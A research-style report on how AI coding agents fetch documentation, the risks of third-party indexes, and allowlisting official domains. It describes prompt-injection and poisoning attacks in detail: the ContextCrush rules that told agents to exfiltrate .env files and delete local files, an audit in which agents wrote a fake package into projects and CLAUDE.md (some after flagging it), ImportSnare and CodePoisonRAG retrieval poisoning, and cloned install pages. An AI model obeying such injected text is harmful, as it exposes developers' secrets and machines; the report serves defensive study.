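# Source restriction and content integrity for AI tools that retrieve documentation

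## How an AI tool fetches documentation and acts on it

Source restriction means that an AI tool looking up a service's software documentation may read only from internet addresses that the service controls. Content integrity means that the text the tool receives is what the service's own writers published. Both have become practical concerns because of coding agents, which are AI models that can take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as write text. Programmers give these agents whole tasks, and the agents look up documentation as they work and often act on it, for example by running an install command they find there.

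In the August 2026 revision of *The /llms.txt file, v2*, Howard (2024) calls such lookups routine and adds that they were largely a prediction when he first wrote. Documentation hosts see the change in their traffic. GitBook (2026) reports that AI rose from under 10% of its documentation traffic in January 2025 to roughly 41% that December. Mintlify's *The internet is being read by agents* counts 222 million agent requests in November 2026 against 62 million human visits, and puts the agent share on its busiest finance and payments sites at 70% in August. These figures count requests rather than tasks, and Yang (2026), who works for Mintlify, points out that an agent that tries three wrong pages before the right one adds four requests to the total. Even allowing generously for this, agents are now a large part of the readership.

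### One lookup, step by step

AcmePay is a fictional payment service whose documentation is at docs.acmepay.example. AcmePay is the publisher, meaning the company or project that runs the service and writes its documentation. The address is its official domain, the internet name under which a publisher serves its own documentation. Some publishers have a few official domains. A developer with a small web shop tells a coding agent to add AcmePay's checkout.

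The agent may remember something about AcmePay from its training, but services rename and retire their API calls, the requests they accept from other programs. So the agent uses a documentation tool, which fetches pages and passes their text to it. According to Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, a page's address can come from the user or from the model, which may have found it in search results. Models also guess addresses. Yang describes a benchmark of 2,400 runs on 20 documentation sites in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex kept trying pages that did not exist. Guessing the wrong page wastes a little time, but guessing the wrong site name is worse because a stranger may own that name.

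Some tools ask the developer for permission at this point. By default, Claude Code's terminal version instead uses a classifier, which reviews the fetch and can block it. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that when a developer approves a URL for the built-in web fetch in Copilot, VS Code's coding assistant, the approval permits contact with the site, but no separate prompt lets the developer review the response before the model uses it.

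The tool now has a name, but it needs a numerical address to connect. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that matches names to addresses. The developer's machine sends the name to a resolver, usually one run by an internet provider or employer. The resolver queries the servers responsible for the ending of the name, then the servers AcmePay has chosen to answer for its own part, and returns an address such as 203.0.113.7. Anyone who controls that answer can choose which server the tool connects to.

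Next the tool opens an HTTPS connection, the encrypted kind that browsers use. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a cryptographic key belongs to docs.acmepay.example. A certificate authority is an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust to sign such statements. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key. The tool checks the authority, the name and the dates, and from then on nobody between the two machines can read the traffic or change it unnoticed. These checks apply only to the name the tool asked for. If it had asked for docs.acme-pay.example, which belongs to somebody else in this example, that site's certificate would also pass.

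The tool usually receives HTML, in which the useful text sits among menus, scripts and advertising. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), based on a developer's observations, reports that Claude Code checked the domain against a list of forbidden ones, fetched the page, converted the HTML to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), trimmed the result and kept a copy for 15 minutes. According to Anthropic, the main model never sees the full text of most pages. It sends a question to a second model, which processes the page and returns an answer. This step may well remove a stray sentence that an attacker has planted, but it is unlikely to remove a false install command, because the install command is what the agent asked for.

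Some lookups don't fetch the live page. OpenAI's search tool has a cached mode that searches saved web content, and Codex has a similar mode. According to *Indexed Web Search* (2026), this exposes the agent to fewer arbitrary web pages but gives it older text. The DNS and HTTPS steps happened earlier, on someone else's machines, so the developer has to trust that they were done correctly.

Finally, the answer enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The agent writes the checkout code and probably runs an install command, which downloads AcmePay's code by name from a package registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classes shell commands as a coding agent's broadest capability, because a single unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install packages with all the user's privileges.

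### llms.txt files and MCP servers

Two recent conventions shorten the search for the right page. One is llms.txt, a Markdown file that a website publishes to guide AI systems to its documentation. AcmePay's would contain the project's name, a short summary and lists of links, preferably to Markdown versions of its pages. Thousands of sites now have one, according to Howard. In Yang's benchmark, showing agents the file cut their error rate by almost 90%, though Mintlify generates these files for its customers and has an interest in the result. According to specification.website's */llms.txt*, the file is an index and does not grant or withhold access. Its links can also lead to other sites. Howard's example, for a Python library called FastHTML, links to several files on GitHub.

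The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface through which a program, the MCP server, offers tools to an agent. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how the model formulates a request, a client library translates it into a protocol message, the server matches the message to one of its tools, and the result returns by the same route. A documentation server typically offers a search tool and a way to open pages directly. Mintlify's servers handled 2.2 million search and page-opening calls in August 2026, split almost evenly between the two.

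Anyone could run an MCP server called "AcmePay Docs." According to the draft Model Context Protocol specification, the protocol does not verify the name a server gives itself, and software should not rely on that name for security decisions. Just connecting to a server is a risk, because its tool descriptions enter the model's context before the agent uses any of the tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* demonstrates an attack that needs only these descriptions. Some MCP servers belong to third-party indexes, which collect many publishers' documentation and serve it to agents. An attacker who gets text into such an index can reach everyone who queries it.

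### Text that exists to be obeyed

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. He argues that the weakness is more fundamental than the one behind SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database through a separate channel, where the database never interprets them as commands. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's request and the fetched page, and David C thinks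 there may never be a complete fix.

Injected instructions are harder to spot in documentation than on most of the web. A shell command would look out of place in a news article, but documentation consists mostly of instructions, such as installing a package, putting a key in a file or running a few lines of code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general difficulty: retrieved material has to influence the answer, or there is little point in retrieving it. To exploit AcmePay's quick-start page, an attacker only has to change the package name in an install command the agent was already going to run. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls this content-only manipulation, in which the action stays the same but its details change.

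A filter for such text therefore has to let most instructions through. *AgentWatcher* (2026) is a monitor that uses written rules to look for injections. Its rules exempt benign instructions that the task requires and content from the source the task names. If the user asks for Alice's email, for example, instructions in that email do not count as an attack. Some such exemption seems reasonable, since without one the monitor would flag every installation guide. But if the task is "add AcmePay's checkout", the second exemption lets through anything in AcmePay's documentation, so protection depends on where the text came from rather than what it contains.

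The experimental evidence mostly supports this picture. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), Kao, Li and colleagues took 500 README files (the introductory documents that accompany software projects) and inserted instructions to send a private file to an outside server. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent the file in up to 85% of trials. That model is old, and the figure should not be applied to current ones. Two other results depend less on the model. None of the 12 rule-based scanners and six AI detectors reliably caught the insertions without flagging too many harmless files. None of 15 human readers noticed the insertions either, but Kao and colleagues had asked them to review the files for clarity, not safety, so this is evidence about casual reading.

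Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, explain why better detectors may not solve the problem. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause: only one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the AI assistant to act. Two commercial-grade injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their argument is informal but hard to dismiss. An attacker can always invent a context that would, if true, make a forbidden action appropriate. A defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones, and the agent lacks the evidence to tell which are true. Documentation looks like a harder case than email because its reader expects instructions. The argument does not rule out using evidence from outside the text, such as a page's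 origin, which software can check without understanding the page.

### What an attacker wants

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) observes that a successful injection makes a chatbot produce harmful text, but can make a coding assistant run commands, edit files and send network requests. Attackers gain the most from running code on the developer's machine. A false package name is enough to achieve this if the agent installs what it reads. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found that agents install what setup instructions list without verifying names or sources.

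The attacker may also want credentials, in this case the secret key that lets the shop charge customers through AcmePay, and may be able to get it without running any code. OpenAI describes how a page can induce a model to load a web address with private data added to the end, which the attacker then reads in the server's logs. The attacker may instead aim for insecure code in the finished shop. If the altered page leaves out the step that checks whether a "payment received" message came from AcmePay, the checkout would still work in every test, but anyone could get free goods by forging that message.

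### Five properties of a fetched page

Whether a page is "genuine" depends on at least five properties, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Property | It holds when | It fails alone when |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the source | the text comes from the server the developer meant | a stranger at docs.acme-pay.example serves an exact, current copy of AcmePay's pages |
| Integrity in transit | the text arrives as the server sent it | the connection drops and the tool accepts the first half of the page |
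| Authorship | the publisher wrote or approved the text | a visitor posts accurate advice in a comment box on AcmePay's site, and nobody at AcmePay has looked at it |
| Freshness | the text is the publisher's current version | a cache returns last month's page, whose instructions still work |
| Correctness | following the text does what the developer wants, safely | AcmePay's own writer mistypes the package name |

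The first of these is known in security as data origin authentication, which *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines as "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed". It is easy to confuse with authorship because the two coincide on a well-run site, but they differ whenever somebody other than the publisher can put text on the publisher's server.

Several of the failures in the table do no harm by themselves, but each removes an obstacle to harm. A stranger who hosts an accurate copy of the documentation can later change it, and an outdated page becomes dangerous once someone finds a vulnerability in the software version it recommends.

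Certificates, hashes and signatures each support some of these properties. A certificate ties a key to a domain, which helps establish identity, and the encrypted connection that the key makes possible protects integrity in transit. The certificate doesn't cover any particular page. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a text. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a different hash. A developer who recorded the hash of AcmePay's quick-start page last week can tell whether today's page is identical, but not who changed it or why. A signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the text and that it is unchanged, so signatures are a natural way to support authorship. They help less with freshness, because last year's page still has a valid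 signature. They don't help with correctness. If AcmePay mistypes the package name and then signs the page, the signature is valid and the agent installs the wrong package.

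## Third-party indexes and copies of documentation

An agent can receive the text of AcmePay's quick-start page without ever contacting docs.acmepay.example, because other people store the text, repackage it and serve it from their own addresses. In this section, a copy is documentation text from anywhere other than the official domain. Copies differ mainly in who can change them.

A mirror is a full copy of a site, maintained by someone other than the site's owner, such as a company that wants AcmePay's manual on its internal network. AcmePay writes the text, but the mirror's operator can change it, as can anyone who breaks into the mirror. A cache is a saved copy of a page that a program keeps to avoid fetching it again. Examples are Claude Code's 15-minute store and the saved web content behind OpenAI's cached search mode. A cache's operator could alter the text but rarely has a reason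 to, so the usual problem is that the copy is out of date. An imitation site is run by a stranger who wants visitors to mistake it for AcmePay's. The stranger controls every word, but most of the text will be AcmePay's own, because copying the real pages is the easiest way to look real.

Several parties can affect what an agent retrieves from a third-party index. AcmePay may have written the original page, but somebody else may have submitted it to the index and chosen which repository or website the index reads. The operator then cuts the pages into short pieces called snippets, ranks them and sometimes adds to them. Some indexes also accept text written by contributors. As a result, it is hard to tell who wrote each part of the answer the agent receives.

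### Why developers use an index

Context7, run by the company Upstash, is a widely used index for coding agents. Its MCP server has been downloaded more than 8 million times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Once a developer connects the server, the agent can look up any library (a package of reusable code) that Context7 lists by name instead of guessing addresses, which agents did badly in Yang's benchmark.

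Awesome Copilot's *Context7-aware development*, an instruction file for coding agents, directs them to use Context7 whenever a task depends on authoritative, current, version-specific documentation, without waiting for the user to ask. Its examples include login flows and cryptography, where mistakes can do a lot of damage.

Upstash's case for Context7 is mostly that it helps users choose well among competing sources. A search for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, turns up dozens of repositories and sites. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) describes a benchmark that runs each time Context7 processes a source. Upstash uses language models to query the source with common questions and other models to grade the answers, then averages the grades to give the source a benchmark score. Upstash admits that the scores aren't perfect. A bigger problem for security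 is that they measure helpfulness, and a poisoned page can be very helpful. In Upstash's illustration, a clone of the official Next.js repository has the same benchmark score as the original, 82.2, and slightly more snippets, so an agent relying on those numbers could easily pick the clone.

Upstash therefore added a reputation score for the account behind each entry. The score is based on the account's age, its followers and contributors, its number of repositories and their stars (GitHub's version of likes). Upstash deducts points for clones. In the same illustration, the official entry is now rated "High" and the clone "Low", and the agent picks the official one. The score is an improvement and would probably stop a lazy attacker. But none of these measurements directly shows whether AcmePay wrote the AcmePay entry, because an old account with many stars could belong to anybody.

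The signals for websites look even weaker. According to *Quality and Safety in Context7*, by Context7 engineer Shannon, they include whether the site uses an encrypted connection, how it looks overall, and how many other sites link to it. Of these, only the links are hard to fake, because an imitation site can easily get a certificate for its own name and copy the original page's appearance.

Context7's website also shows a checkmark beside "verified" libraries. A library qualifies if it has a trust score of at least 9, if it has a score of at least 6 and is among the 100 libraries that agents look up most, or if its owner has claimed it. Usage is an odd criterion for verification, and an attacker can inflate it by repeatedly looking up his own library, although reaching the top 100 that way would presumably take a lot of traffic. An attacker who owns a malicious library can also simply claim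 it. For now, the checkmark is only a visual aid for people browsing the site, but Shannon writes that Upstash plans to use it in the ranking, where it would influence agents.

Anyone can submit a repository or website to Context7, so it runs submissions through two stages of prompt-injection detection. Upstash says it blocks snippets that its detector flags with high confidence. That threshold is sensible because documentation is full of legitimate commands, but it also lets doubtful cases through. Kao and colleagues got poor results from 18 scanners and detectors, so probably no filter catches most careful attacks. Users can also report bad entries, and Upstash says it has updated or disabled hundreds of repositories in response.

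Context7 normally stores only the newest version of a library's documentation, and older versions appear only if the owner configures them. A shop still running AcmePay's previous release may therefore get instructions for the current one, even though the usual selling point is fresh text for the right version. Context7 also uses language models to write descriptions of the snippets, so part of what the agent reads never appeared on the publisher's site and has no original to check it against.

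The Context7 README claims less than the blog posts do. It warns that the community contributes the projects and that Context7 cannot guarantee the documentation's accuracy, completeness or security.

### ContextCrush

In February 2026, researchers at Noma Labs, part of the security company Noma Security, disclosed a flaw in Context7 that they named ContextCrush. Context7 let a library's maintainers write "custom rules" to help AI assistants interpret the documentation, for example, to explain that a new function replaces an old one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Context7 delivered these rules to agents verbatim, with no filtering, through the same trusted channel as the documentation. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, so exploiting the flaw took very little skill.

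An attacker can register a library, write malicious rules for it and wait for a developer's agent to look it up. Noma's researchers tried this with a poisoned entry. In its rules, they instructed the AI assistant to search for .env files, which often contain passwords and secret keys, send their contents to a repository under the attacker's control, and then delete local files as a supposed clean-up. The attacker needs no direct access to the victim's computer, because the agent already has all the access the attack requires.

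The attack works only if someone looks up the attacker's library, which may never happen if the name is obscure. Noma replied that attackers can manipulate the signals that make a library look credible, including GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores. That seems right in principle, and an obvious way to try it is to gain a checkmark through usage. Nobody knows how many developers a real attacker would have reached.

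Noma disclosed the flaw on February 18. Upstash started work the next day and released a fix on February 23 that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Upstash had published its account of snippet scanning only two months earlier, but the scanner examined documentation and didn't cover the route by which the rules reached the agent. Each new kind of text in an index needs its own check. Upstash seems to have reached the same conclusion, since Shannon mentions a separate detection pipeline for "skills", a newer type of instruction file.

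Letting people attach instructions to documentation can be reasonable when they work with the people who receive them. Context7's *Manage Rules* describes a paid feature that lets a team's administrators write guidelines, which Context7 places ahead of every document the team retrieves. The feature works much like the library rules that Noma exploited, but those let one stranger write instructions for another stranger's agent.

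### One flaw, two severity scores

The flaw later entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-75130, and published ratings of its severity differ. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, which credits Noma's Eli Ainhorn with the discovery, rates it 6.4 out of 10, or "medium". Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) rates it 9, or "critical", and attributes that rating to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs. CraftedSignal, a feed of security advisories, also lists 9 but labels it "high". But NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) contains no NVD assessment and displays VulnCheck's 6.4.

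The two scores most likely differ because they come from different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). VulnCheck used version 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable product separately from harm to other systems. VulnCheck recorded no harm to Context7 itself and high harm to the systems connected to it, which lowers the score. Version 3.1 has a single set of harm ratings and raises the score when damage spreads beyond the vulnerable product. The 3.1 formula gives exactly 9.0 for the same facts: an attack over the network, low complexity, an attacker with an ordinary account, some action by the user, and high harm elsewhere. This is an inference, since neither Security Arsenal nor CraftedSignal states which version it used, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

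The disagreement hardly matters to a developer. The lower score is lower because the risk was to the developer's laptop, not to Context7's servers.

It is less clear which versions are affected. The NVD entry appeared on August 18, six months after Noma's disclosure, and covers Context7 "through 2.1.2". Neither it nor VulnCheck's advisory mentions the February fix. The MCP server gets its text from Upstash's systems, so a repair there should have protected people on old versions too, but updating is still the safe choice. For anyone who couldn't turn the feature off, Security Arsenal also suggested temporarily disconnecting Context7 and using the documentation on vendors' own sites.

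### The Context Hub audit

Context Hub is an open-source index of more than 1,000 documents on different APIs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it by asking whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer each other's questions. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, maintainers accept them, and agents fetch them through an MCP server. A document can carry a label marking its source as official, but whoever writes the document can add that label themselves.

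In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what agents would do with a poisoned document from this index. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports the results. Shmueli develops LAP, a competing tool, so he had a commercial reason to find problems, but he discloses this and publishes the full tables.

Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Stripe's checkout and one for Plaid, a service that connects apps to bank accounts. In each guide, he included a nonexistent package in the install commands and code examples, along with an instruction for the agent to add the package as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts work. He then had Claude Code build a small project from each guide using three Anthropic models, Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet, and Opus (the largest), at four effort settings. He ran each combination ten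 times, for a total of 240 runs. Every run began in an isolated environment with a clean project folder, and a script searched the resulting files for the fake package's name.

| Result, out of 40 runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: fake package written into the project's code and requirements | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: project instructions changed | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: agent warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 30 |
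| Stripe: fake package written into the project's code and requirements | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: project instructions changed | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: agent warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the fake package into the code in all 80 of its runs and never mentioned a problem. Opus never wrote it into the code, but in 15 of 40 Stripe runs it added the package to the project instructions in CLAUDE.md as a dependency. That may be worse than it sounds, because developers usually store CLAUDE.md with the rest of the project. A colleague who later downloads the project gets the poisoned rule too, and so does their agent. Deleting the bad document from the index would not remove the rule from CLAUDE.md.

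Across both guides, Sonnet gave a warning in 38 of 80 runs and Opus in 39, but Sonnet wrote the fake package into 35 projects and Opus into none. In some sessions Sonnet flagged the package as suspicious and added it anyway. A developer who relied on the agent for warnings would often have been wrong to trust Sonnet and would always have been wrong to trust Haiku.

Higher effort settings didn't reliably help either. On Stripe, Sonnet wrote the fake package in 7 of 10 runs at low effort, none at high effort and 3 at maximum effort. Opus, by contrast, changed the project instructions more often at high effort (6 of 10 runs) than at low effort (1 of 10). With ten runs per setting, some of this variation is surely noise. Shmueli also points out that the two guides differ in structure, so the gap between Plaid and Stripe can't be attributed to how well the models know each service.

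My main reservations would apply to any audit of this kind, but they matter.

The prompts told the agent to look everything up in Context Hub and follow the setup steps it found there, which makes it more likely to obey a poisoned file. Shmueli also served the poisoned files from his own disk instead of submitting them to the real index. The runs therefore show how agents treat a bad document once they have it, but don't test whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted one. As some evidence that they might have, he reports that documentation changes were accepted within hours, sometimes with a core team member approving their own, while three security fixes, including one that would have added a content integrity check, sat without a review. Still, a maintainer might have noticed an unfamiliar package in a guide to Stripe. The rates apply to the models available in March, and Anthropic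 has released newer ones since.

Nothing malicious ran in the audit, because the packages didn't exist. In a real attack, somebody would still have to run the install command, though Bagmar and Saraf found that agents will do this themselves. Shmueli also suggests, but didn't test, that a running malicious package could add the attacker's server to the list of sources in Context Hub's settings. Every later lookup would then include the attacker's text.

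### How much poison it takes

A single poisoned document can affect a model's answers even in an index with thousands of good ones. Many retrieval systems turn each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same with the question. They return the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, often ten or fewer, and the model receives only those. A poisoned document therefore only has to rank above other documents on the same subject, however large the rest of the index is.

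*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) builds an attack around this. The attacker wants the model to import a malicious package in place of a popular one. He doesn't know what developers will ask, so he collects typical programming questions and finds the documents they retrieve. He then searches for a string of at most 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) that moves each document's embedding closer to those questions. The string can be gibberish, which a reader may take for a formatting fault. He also adds a code comment recommending the malicious package, using the wording that worked best in tests on a small model of his own.

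Ye and colleagues held back a fifth of their questions for testing and counted a success whenever the malicious package appeared in an import statement. Their abstract gives success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts in Python. Among the commercial models, only GPT-4o-mini exceeded 50% for matplotlib, at 68%. The rate was 27% for DeepSeek-v3 and 10% for GPT-4o. The highest result for any commercial model was 96%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a library in the programming language Rust, though all four of these models are now old.

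Packages that added a reassuring word or a version number to a familiar name got past the models fairly often, but the models tended to correct misspellings, the usual way of tricking people. A package with "malware" in its name got through 53% of the time on two models, though the rates for that library probably rest on about 15 questions, since they are all multiples of one fifteenth.

In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up between 0.02% and 2.8% of the whole collection. However, the attacker had poisoned every relevant document that his practice questions turned up, and for matplotlib about seven of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned. A separate test with DeepSeek-v3 better shows how small a share can have an effect. The attack began to work better once the attacker had poisoned 3% of the documents mentioning matplotlib, or 0.01% of the collection, although success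 was not yet likely at that level.

The attack also weakens when the attacker guesses the wrong retrieval system. For scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the success rate fell from 45% to 13% with one alternative system and to zero with two others. Real indexes add ranking steps that an outsider can't see, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that these may weaken the attack. They report that it worked on the coding agents Cursor and Copilot but give no success rates for them.

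*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an attack that alters the code itself. The attacker takes a correct function and removes only the step that makes it safe. In one example, the original function checks that a requested file is inside the log folder, while the altered version just trims spaces from the file's name. The attacker then adds a comment claiming that the code has dealt with the danger. An agent that copies the function produces a program that works but is vulnerable.

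They placed 85 poisoned functions among 12,053 sound ones, a share of 0.7%. The attack needs even less, because only one poisoned function was aimed at each programming request, or roughly 0.008% of the collection. All 85 appeared in the top three results for their requests. Three small open models then reproduced the intended weakness in 80% to 93% of cases. With security advice added to the prompt as a defence, they did so in 40% to 71%.

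The attack doesn't account for all of these failures. When Gadey and colleagues gave Code Llama, the most vulnerable of the three models, safe versions of the same functions, it still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases, compared with 79 when the functions were poisoned. The attack therefore roughly tripled an already high rate. The false comments contributed almost nothing, since the attack succeeded 77 times without them. Filters that look for suspicious wording may miss this kind of attack because there may be no such wording.

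The test conditions behind the perfect retrieval score favored the attacker, because each request described the function the attacker had prepared. Rewording the requests didn't affect retrieval, but across 50 programming tasks that the attacker hadn't anticipated, poisoned functions reached the model in only 8 and produced the weakness in 6. The success rates also depend on the judge: for one model, the first AI judge found the weakness in 80% of outputs and a second found it in all of them. The collection held code samples rather than documentation pages.

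Neither experiment involved Context7 or Context Hub, so the percentages should not be applied to them. The underlying retrieval risk does apply. An attacker can predict a question such as "How do I add AcmePay's checkout?", and an index may hold only a handful of documents that answer it, so adding one malicious document could be enough to influence the answer.

### Indexes with fewer authors

Most of the problems so far come from accepting contributions from strangers, which an index doesn't have to do. According to Context7's security page, companies that host the service themselves can turn off public documentation, so that agents search only what the company has indexed privately. Other users can choose which public libraries their agents may see. LAP compiles its entries automatically from publishers' official API specifications and accepts no community contributions.

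Arrangements like these keep the single interface and the search while removing most of the people who could tamper with the text. The operator could still tamper with it, and the operator's software could still introduce errors. A publisher could sign its entries to make changes detectable, but the signature would have to cover the final text the agent reads, including any descriptions the index adds.

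Whether an index is worth using depends on the library. For a small project whose documentation sits in scattered files, a good index may be the only convenient source, and a slightly stale answer is often better than the model's memory. AcmePay, by contrast, has a maintained site that the agent can read directly, and the code in question handles money. An index would save the developer a little searching but give several more parties a chance to alter the payment code.

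### Imitation install pages

Instead of using an index, attackers can copy the publisher's site. Unlike the attacks above, this one has many real cases. Push Security's *InstallFix* describes a campaign, still spreading in March 2026, that used near-perfect clones of the installation page for Claude Code. The clones reproduced the layout, branding and documentation menu, but the attackers had changed the install commands to fetch malware from their own server. Clicking on anything else sent the visitor to the real site, so a victim could run the command and continue reading genuine documentation without suspecting anything.

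The malware, Amatera, steals saved passwords, browser cookies and the session tokens that keep people logged in. Victims reached the pages through Google ads that appeared above the genuine search results for Claude Code. Push Security sells a product that detects such pages, but its report includes the domains and commands, which other researchers can check.

An agent that picks its sources from search results could also land on a malicious page, although these victims were people and an agent's search tool may not show it advertisements. Push Security also describes malicious GitHub repositories that posed as installers for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and gained visibility from Bing's AI search results. An agent would miss the small oddities that sometimes alert a person to such a page, especially if a second model had already summarized it in an answer containing the install command.

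The clones are hard to identify by address. Several were hosted on Cloudflare Pages and Squarespace, where thousands of legitimate sites share the same parent domain. Many had "claude" and "code" in their names, as the real address does. An agent that fetched only from the publisher's own domain would have avoided all of these clones. That restriction would not have stopped another attack in the same report, in which attackers used a public sharing feature to put malicious commands on claude.ai itself. People viewed those pages more than 15,000 times before they were taken down.

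## Restricting retrieval to the official domain

An allowlist would have kept an agent away from the cloned install pages. It is a short list of the hosts from which a service's publisher serves its documentation. The host is the part of an address that names the site, such as docs.acmepay.example. When an agent looks up a service, the documentation tool fetches a page only if the page's host is on that service's list. If the server redirects the tool to a new address, the new host has to be on the list too. The tool refuses everything else, including accurate mirrors, good tutorials and Context7's entry for the same library.

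The tool never has to judge what a page contains, but the rule protects the developer only if six premises are true:

1. The publisher controls the official domain.
2. The tool knows which domain that is.
3. The tool's address check admits only that domain.
4. The connection reaches the publisher's server.
5. The server returns what the publisher approved.
6. What the publisher approved is safe to follow.

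If all six premises hold, the agent reads what the publisher meant it to read and can safely act on it. Different people are responsible for different premises, and fixing one does little for the rest. For example, a correct address check doesn't help if the list contains the wrong name. The first three premises concern names, and a developer can test them without opening a connection. Premise 4 depends on DNS and certificates, premise 5 on the security of the publisher's site, and premise 6 on how careful the publisher is. The next three sections test the premises in that order.

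### Who can write on the domain

Premise 1 holds for AcmePay because it has registered its own domain and only its staff can publish at docs.acmepay.example. Many projects have no domain of their own and keep their documentation on a shared host such as GitHub, where anyone with a free account can publish under the same domain. An allowlist entry for github.com therefore admits a repository that an attacker has just created as well as AcmePay's.

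Vaughan's *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* gives a sample allowlist of five domains for OpenAI's coding agent, including github.com and stackoverflow.com. Programmers have good reasons to want both, but both host user-generated content. The security firm PromptArmor warns in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that such sites let an attacker's text in under a trusted name.

According to *CVE-2026-54316* (OSV, 2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, Anthropic made the mistake of pre-approving the bare hostname huggingface.co in Claude Code, so the agent fetched any page there without asking. Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models, and anyone can open a repository on it. In the published data-leak attack, an attacker who has already got text into the agent's context tells it to request particular files from the attacker's repository. Hugging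 Face counts each request as a download, and the attacker reads the leaked data from the counts. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. For documentation, the greater worry is that the same approval would presumably have let the agent read any text the attacker stored in the repository.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes two more cases of outsiders publishing on reputable hosts. The security company counted more than 17,000 phishing pages on GitBook, many styled as product documentation. It also found that when Perplexity, an AI search engine, was asked about the login page for the bank Wells Fargo, it answered with a fake page on sites.google.com. An allowlist entry for google.com would have let that page through, because an entry usually covers subdomains such as sites.google.com.

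The fix depends on how the host separates its users. GitHub's free web hosting gives each account its own subdomain, such as langchain-ai.github.io, so listing the full subdomain is enough. On github.com itself, all accounts share one host and differ only in the path, the part of the address after the host, so the entry has to include the path. Not every tool allows this. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual for fetching pages through the Claude API, accepts entries such as example.com/blog. GitHub lets a repository's owner limit Copilot's coding agent to one path and everything beneath it. A firewall outside the agent can't normally read the path, because HTTPS encrypts it. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the firewall for its automated agent workflows can filter by path only after the user lets it decrypt the traffic.

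If AcmePay hosts a forum on its own domain, premise 1 holds because AcmePay controls the domain, but premise 5 fails because nobody at AcmePay has approved the posts. An allowlist entry for acmepay.example would admit a forum at community.acmepay.example, but a narrower entry for docs.acmepay.example would exclude it. When user text shares a host with official text, as the malicious shared pages on claude.ai did, a path entry can exclude the user text if the site keeps it under a separate path. An allowlist cannot separate a documentation page from the comments at the bottom of that page.

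### How the tool learns the right name

The safest arrangement is for the publisher to build its domain name into the tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a documentation server that works this way, with one tool that reads AWS documentation pages and another that queries AWS's own search service. The developer chooses only between the global documentation and the version for China, and neither the developer nor the model has to work out where AWS keeps its manuals. The developer does have to make sure the server is genuine, but only once, at installation, rather than at every lookup. The drawback is that each server covers one publisher, so a developer who uses thirty services would need thirty servers, and most publishers don't offer one.

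A general tool can instead take the domain from its settings. mcpdoc is an open-source MCP server that reads documentation through llms.txt files. According to PyPI's *MCP LLMS-TXT Documentation Server*, the developer gives mcpdoc the address of an llms.txt file, and mcpdoc adds only that file's domain to its allowed list. If the file is local, mcpdoc adds no domains, and the developer has to name them. I think this is a good default because a developer who chooses a remote file doesn't have to set the domain separately.

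Restricting retrieval to the official domain has two weak points. First, if a developer copies the llms.txt address from a fake tutorial, the agent will read only the fake site. Second, mcpdoc and Codex's search settings each keep one list of allowed domains for all sources. If that list contains thirty publishers' domains, a page on any of them can supply text for a question about AcmePay, so one badly run site can make the payment code unsafe. A stricter tool would keep a separate list for each service.

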